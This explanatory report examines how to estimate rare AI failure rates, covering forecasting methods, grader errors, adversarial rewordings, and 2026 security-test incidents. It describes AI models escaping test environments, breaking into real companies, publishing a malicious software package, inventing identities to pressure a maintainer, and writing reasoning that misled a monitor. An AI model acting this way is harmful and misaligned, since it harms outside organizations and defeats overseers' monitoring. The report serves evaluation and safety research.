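One proposed solution is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast, instead of changing the forecasting method. During training, researchers repeatedly divide a large set of queries into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. For an agent crossing a grid with traps, it cut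 the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to improve the agent's performance cut it by a factor of 15.

A model's failures can become easier to forecast because the model gets worse. In a version of the password game without safeguards against this, the forecast improved greatly, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main method therefore blocks changes that would directly raise a query's risk. In the first attempts on the WildChat prompts, the models' forecasts also improved, but their replies to ordinary questions turned mostly into asterisks.

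A gentler version kept the models usable, with normal answers to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts, and cut the squared error on WildChat by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The approach is promising for developers who control training, but because it trains on the risk score, a model could learn to lower the score without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training. For the password game, they did this by sampling longer replies, and found no leaks from the trained model in 8,064 attempts, compared with 388 from the original.

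### A grader's mistakes add up

Repeated sampling magnifies false alarms as well as real failures. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 1 safe answer in 10,000 will raise at least one false alarm on 63 percent of safe queries if each query is sampled 10,000 times.

Angell and colleagues' results suggest their judge did better than this. It flagged an answer from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9 percent of queries. If false alarms fall evenly across queries, its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers can't have been much above 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most about 18 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent. But Llama's answers may be harder to judge, so a human check of the flagged answers would be more convincing.

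The doubt is greater for the study of which prompts to retest. One author graded 200 answers without seeing the automated grader's labels, and agreed with it on 80 percent. Against the human grades, the automated grader's precision was 81.1 percent and its sensitivity 76.0 percent, which implies that it flagged 17 of the 104 answers the human considered safe. Nearly half of the checked answers were unsafe, so the sample did not represent the full set, and the false-positive rate over all of Gemma's answers must have been far lower. But even a rate of 0.03 percent, spread evenly over 150 tries per prompt, could produce as many "hidden failures" as Gemma showed. The classifier learned from the same grader's labels, so it may partly be predicting which prompts lead to grading errors.

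If a judge overlooks a whole category of harmful answers, importance sampling will give a precise estimate that leaves out that category, which lowers the estimated failure rate.

### New wordings and determined attackers

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, but small differences between them can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28 percent in the worst rewording. The exact ratio means little, because the first number is far too small to confirm by brute force and the second is the highest of 25. But shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that the estimate for one wording of a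 request is a poor predictor of the estimate for another.

They did predict the worst case well when they used 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings as a test set to forecast the rest. This was an easy version of the problem because they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the rest would also have had other versions in the test set. Predicting the worst case for a new kind of request would be harder.

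Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for weak queries and share them. Suppose users discover one of the patchy model's weak queries, and such queries go from 1 in 1,000 of all queries to 1 in 10. The model's average failure rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, even though the model hadn't changed. The even model's rate would stay the same.

Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts with attackers who adapt. They suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the elicitation probabilities of live queries. This would show gradual changes in what people ask and might reveal that the tail is departing from the extrapolated trend before that causes a failure. It would help much less against a trick that spreads among users within hours.

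## AI models that broke into real systems during security tests in 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organizations during security tests. Extrapolation is for failures that nobody has seen yet, but these developers had already seen a handful of very serious ones and had no good way to estimate a rate from them.

The most detailed account, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four incidents. All occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

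- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to abandon the task, and then broke into an outsider's system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
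- An internal research model lost its target, searched nearby addresses and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognizing the company's name.

### How the incidents came to light

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents.

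That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed them in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

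CTV News reports that Meta confirmed one break-in at another company, which happened after the testing firm Irregular mistakenly gave a model internet access. Google confirmed that Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during an Irregular test. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models retrieved no information.

In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

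In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behavior. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

Anthropic also named different incidents as the worst in its two accounts. In July, it attributed the most serious impact to Opus 4.7, which had reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5. An incident can therefore be severe because of the damage it did or because of what it suggests the model might do next.

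### Four events and no agreed denominator

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *λ*, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is

*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!.

The 95 percent interval for *λ* runs from about 1.1, where four or more incidents would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, to about 10.2, where four or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The data are therefore compatible with an average of anywhere from about one to about ten incidents if Anthropic repeated the same testing with nothing fixed.

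The real uncertainty is wider because Anthropic's four incidents were not independent. All four happened in environments built by one partner, and Willison (2026) notes that Irregular was involved in the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If a shared mistake means the four incidents provide only as much information as one, the interval is about 0.03 to 5.6.

A count becomes a rate only when we divide it by a number of opportunities, and the choice of denominator matters enormously:

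| Denominator | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in Anthropic's first search | 3 incidents in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts in its wider search | 4 incidents in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 9 runs in 43 | 1 in 5 |

The first two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they describe almost the same incidents. The wider search included training episodes and many tests unrelated to security, where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Including them is like including winter days in a beach's record. A better denominator would be the number of security tests in which the internet connection was actually open, but Anthropic did not report that number in either account.

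AISI does report the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. Of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and nine involved Mythos 5, or 21 percent of Mythos 5's runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 11 to 35 percent. They weren't all independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. The 21 percent applies only to this unusual test, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

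### How a search affects the count

Anthropic looked for internet access because OpenAI's models had reached the internet. A search that starts from a known incident tends to find similar ones, so this one could have missed a model that falsified results or damaged files without going online. The count of four covers only failures that involved internet access.

The wider search found all four known incidents, but this is limited evidence that it finds most incidents. A search with a sensitivity of 0.47 would find all four with probability 0.47⁴, or about 5 percent, so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, which makes the result even weaker evidence.

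A model's written reasoning can also mislead the system reviewing it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which is apparently why the monitor flagged so few actions when the reasoning was included. The wider search also used Claude as a reviewer, so it may have had the same weakness.

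Public counts of these incidents also depend on companies disclosing them. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Victims can't be relied on to report intrusions either, since the two organizations Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed theirs.

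These problems lower the count, but an industry-wide count can also be too high. People started counting because of the Hugging Face break-in, so a period that begins with that break-in is certain to contain at least one event.

METR (2026) reports that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations, but it doesn't give the number of runs scanned. Without that number, readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of such hacking.

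### What the published scores had shown

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests, slightly behind Claude Mythos Preview, and ahead of all earlier Claude models. Those earlier models include Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and got a very different ranking:

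| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempted escape from a test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was about four times as likely as Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 to do something severely harmful. Opus 5 also did worse than Sonnet 5, although Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, as measured by the company's automated behavioral audit.

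These percentages don't predict how the models would behave in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harm and the scenarios were simulated, as some models correctly concluded. The rankings also depend on the scenario. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the worst of its production models in every replication, but in Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 attempted to escape more often.

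Averages can hide rare, severe behavior even when a test includes it. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives the model a misalignment score of about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A model could average 1.4 by scoring 2 in 40 percent of conversations and 1 in the rest, or by scoring 10 in 4.4 percent and 1 in the rest. The second pattern would be far more worrying.

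*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of notes, reports a narrower, more relevant measure, the failure rate on a test of destructive actions. The rate was 25.0 percent for Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. These figures showed that Claude models could be destructive, but the trend was reassuring.

For Mythos 5, the main problem was probably incomplete test coverage. Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so no method of averaging the results could have shown how the model would behave in one.

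Anthropic also chose between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. It picked the one trained without some of the exercises that teach models to respect boundaries, because employees found it more usable. Anthropic's alignment tests showed only a small decline in that version, within the variation it had seen between training runs. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to remove those exercises.

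The written parts of the system cards gave more warning of reckless behavior than the scores did, though they didn't show how severe it could become. Anthropic highlighted "rare, highly-capable reckless actions" at the start of the Mythos Preview alignment assessment. The June card reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal activity suggested it was aware they were transgressive.

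### Counting harm instead of cases

One response is to give severe cases more weight. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, does this for models that predict when a robot is about to get into trouble. Straying from the path has a cost of 1, a near miss with an obstacle 5, and a collision 25. Two of the study's measures would also work for AI monitors:

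- Severe-case sensitivity is the share of near misses and collisions that the model flags.
- The share of harm caught is 1 − (total cost of missed failures / total cost of all failures).

Ferzana trained several versions of a simple classifier on data from 2,000 simulated robot journeys. The baseline corrected only for the rarity of failures. Another version also gave serious failures more weight, and an adaptive version raised that weight further when the robot was moving fast, close to an obstacle or getting unreliable sensor readings.

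| Training method | Severe-case sensitivity | Share of harm caught | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.1% | 86.0% | 0.852 | 14.3% |
| Weighted by cost | 98.5% | 97.7% | 0.804 | 33.3% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.748 | 49.9% |

F1 ranks the three methods in the reverse order of the severity measures. But much of the gain in sensitivity to severe cases came from warning more often. When Ferzana set both weighted versions to a false-positive rate of about 33 percent, the adaptive one caught 98.6 percent of severe cases and the other caught 98.4 percent.

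The 2,000 journeys included no collisions, so every severe case was a near miss. In a separate simulation with 108 collisions, the adaptive version flagged 98.4 percent of the moments before a collision but also raised false alarms on 79.9 percent of safe moments. Ferzana considers this trade-off defensible only where a collision would be catastrophic.

The weights of 1, 5 and 25 are an engineering judgment. Ferzana found that training with weights of 1, 2 and 5 still gave a severe-case sensitivity of 96.0 percent, so the benefit for this classifier didn't depend on the exact numbers. But the weights can determine which of two monitors looks better when they miss different cases.

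Anthropic tested its monitors on three of its four incidents. An offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one. Auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool, would have stopped Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 but mostly failed to stop the research model.

| Weighting | Harm caught by offline monitor | Harm caught by auto mode |
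|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 67% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 counts five times | 86% | 86% |
| Mythos 5 counts five times | 29% | 86% |

The monitors tie if we give most weight to the incident with the most serious impact. Auto mode is far ahead if we give most weight to the incident with the most worrying behavior. Counting the research model five times would put the offline monitor equally far ahead. Evaluators should fix these weights before anyone sees the results, as they should with the relative weight of misses and false alarms used to set a threshold.

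A third safeguard, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, would have caught all three incidents. But they flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet. They flag so much that Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests.

### Listing incidents beside the rates

Unlike a single number, an incident list can describe what the model did, what access it had and what stopped it, so readers can judge the severity of a break-in themselves. They can also revise that judgment when new evidence appears, as Anthropic did between July and September. The AISI case caused no known harm, but its description shows that this outcome depended partly on an alert maintainer.

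Developers can also learn from incidents what to test. Anthropic turned its models' break-ins into simulated exercises that it can repeat with each new model, so it can measure how often the behavior occurs in a known number of runs. Those exercises would have been hard to design from an average score.

A single case can be very misleading. In July, Anthropic pointed out that its research model had stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautioned that this needed more testing. When Anthropic later replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original good behavior may have been luck.

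Incident lists can also contain duplicates and inconsistent judgments. Two entries in the OECD's AI incident monitor appear to describe the same Meta break-in. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the break-in as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

A model that gets more testing has more chances to appear on a list of models that took unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would both be on such a list for AISI's tests, but readers couldn't compare them without run counts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent and the models equally prone to this behavior, a gap that large would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The runs weren't fully independent, so the evidence is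 weaker than that.
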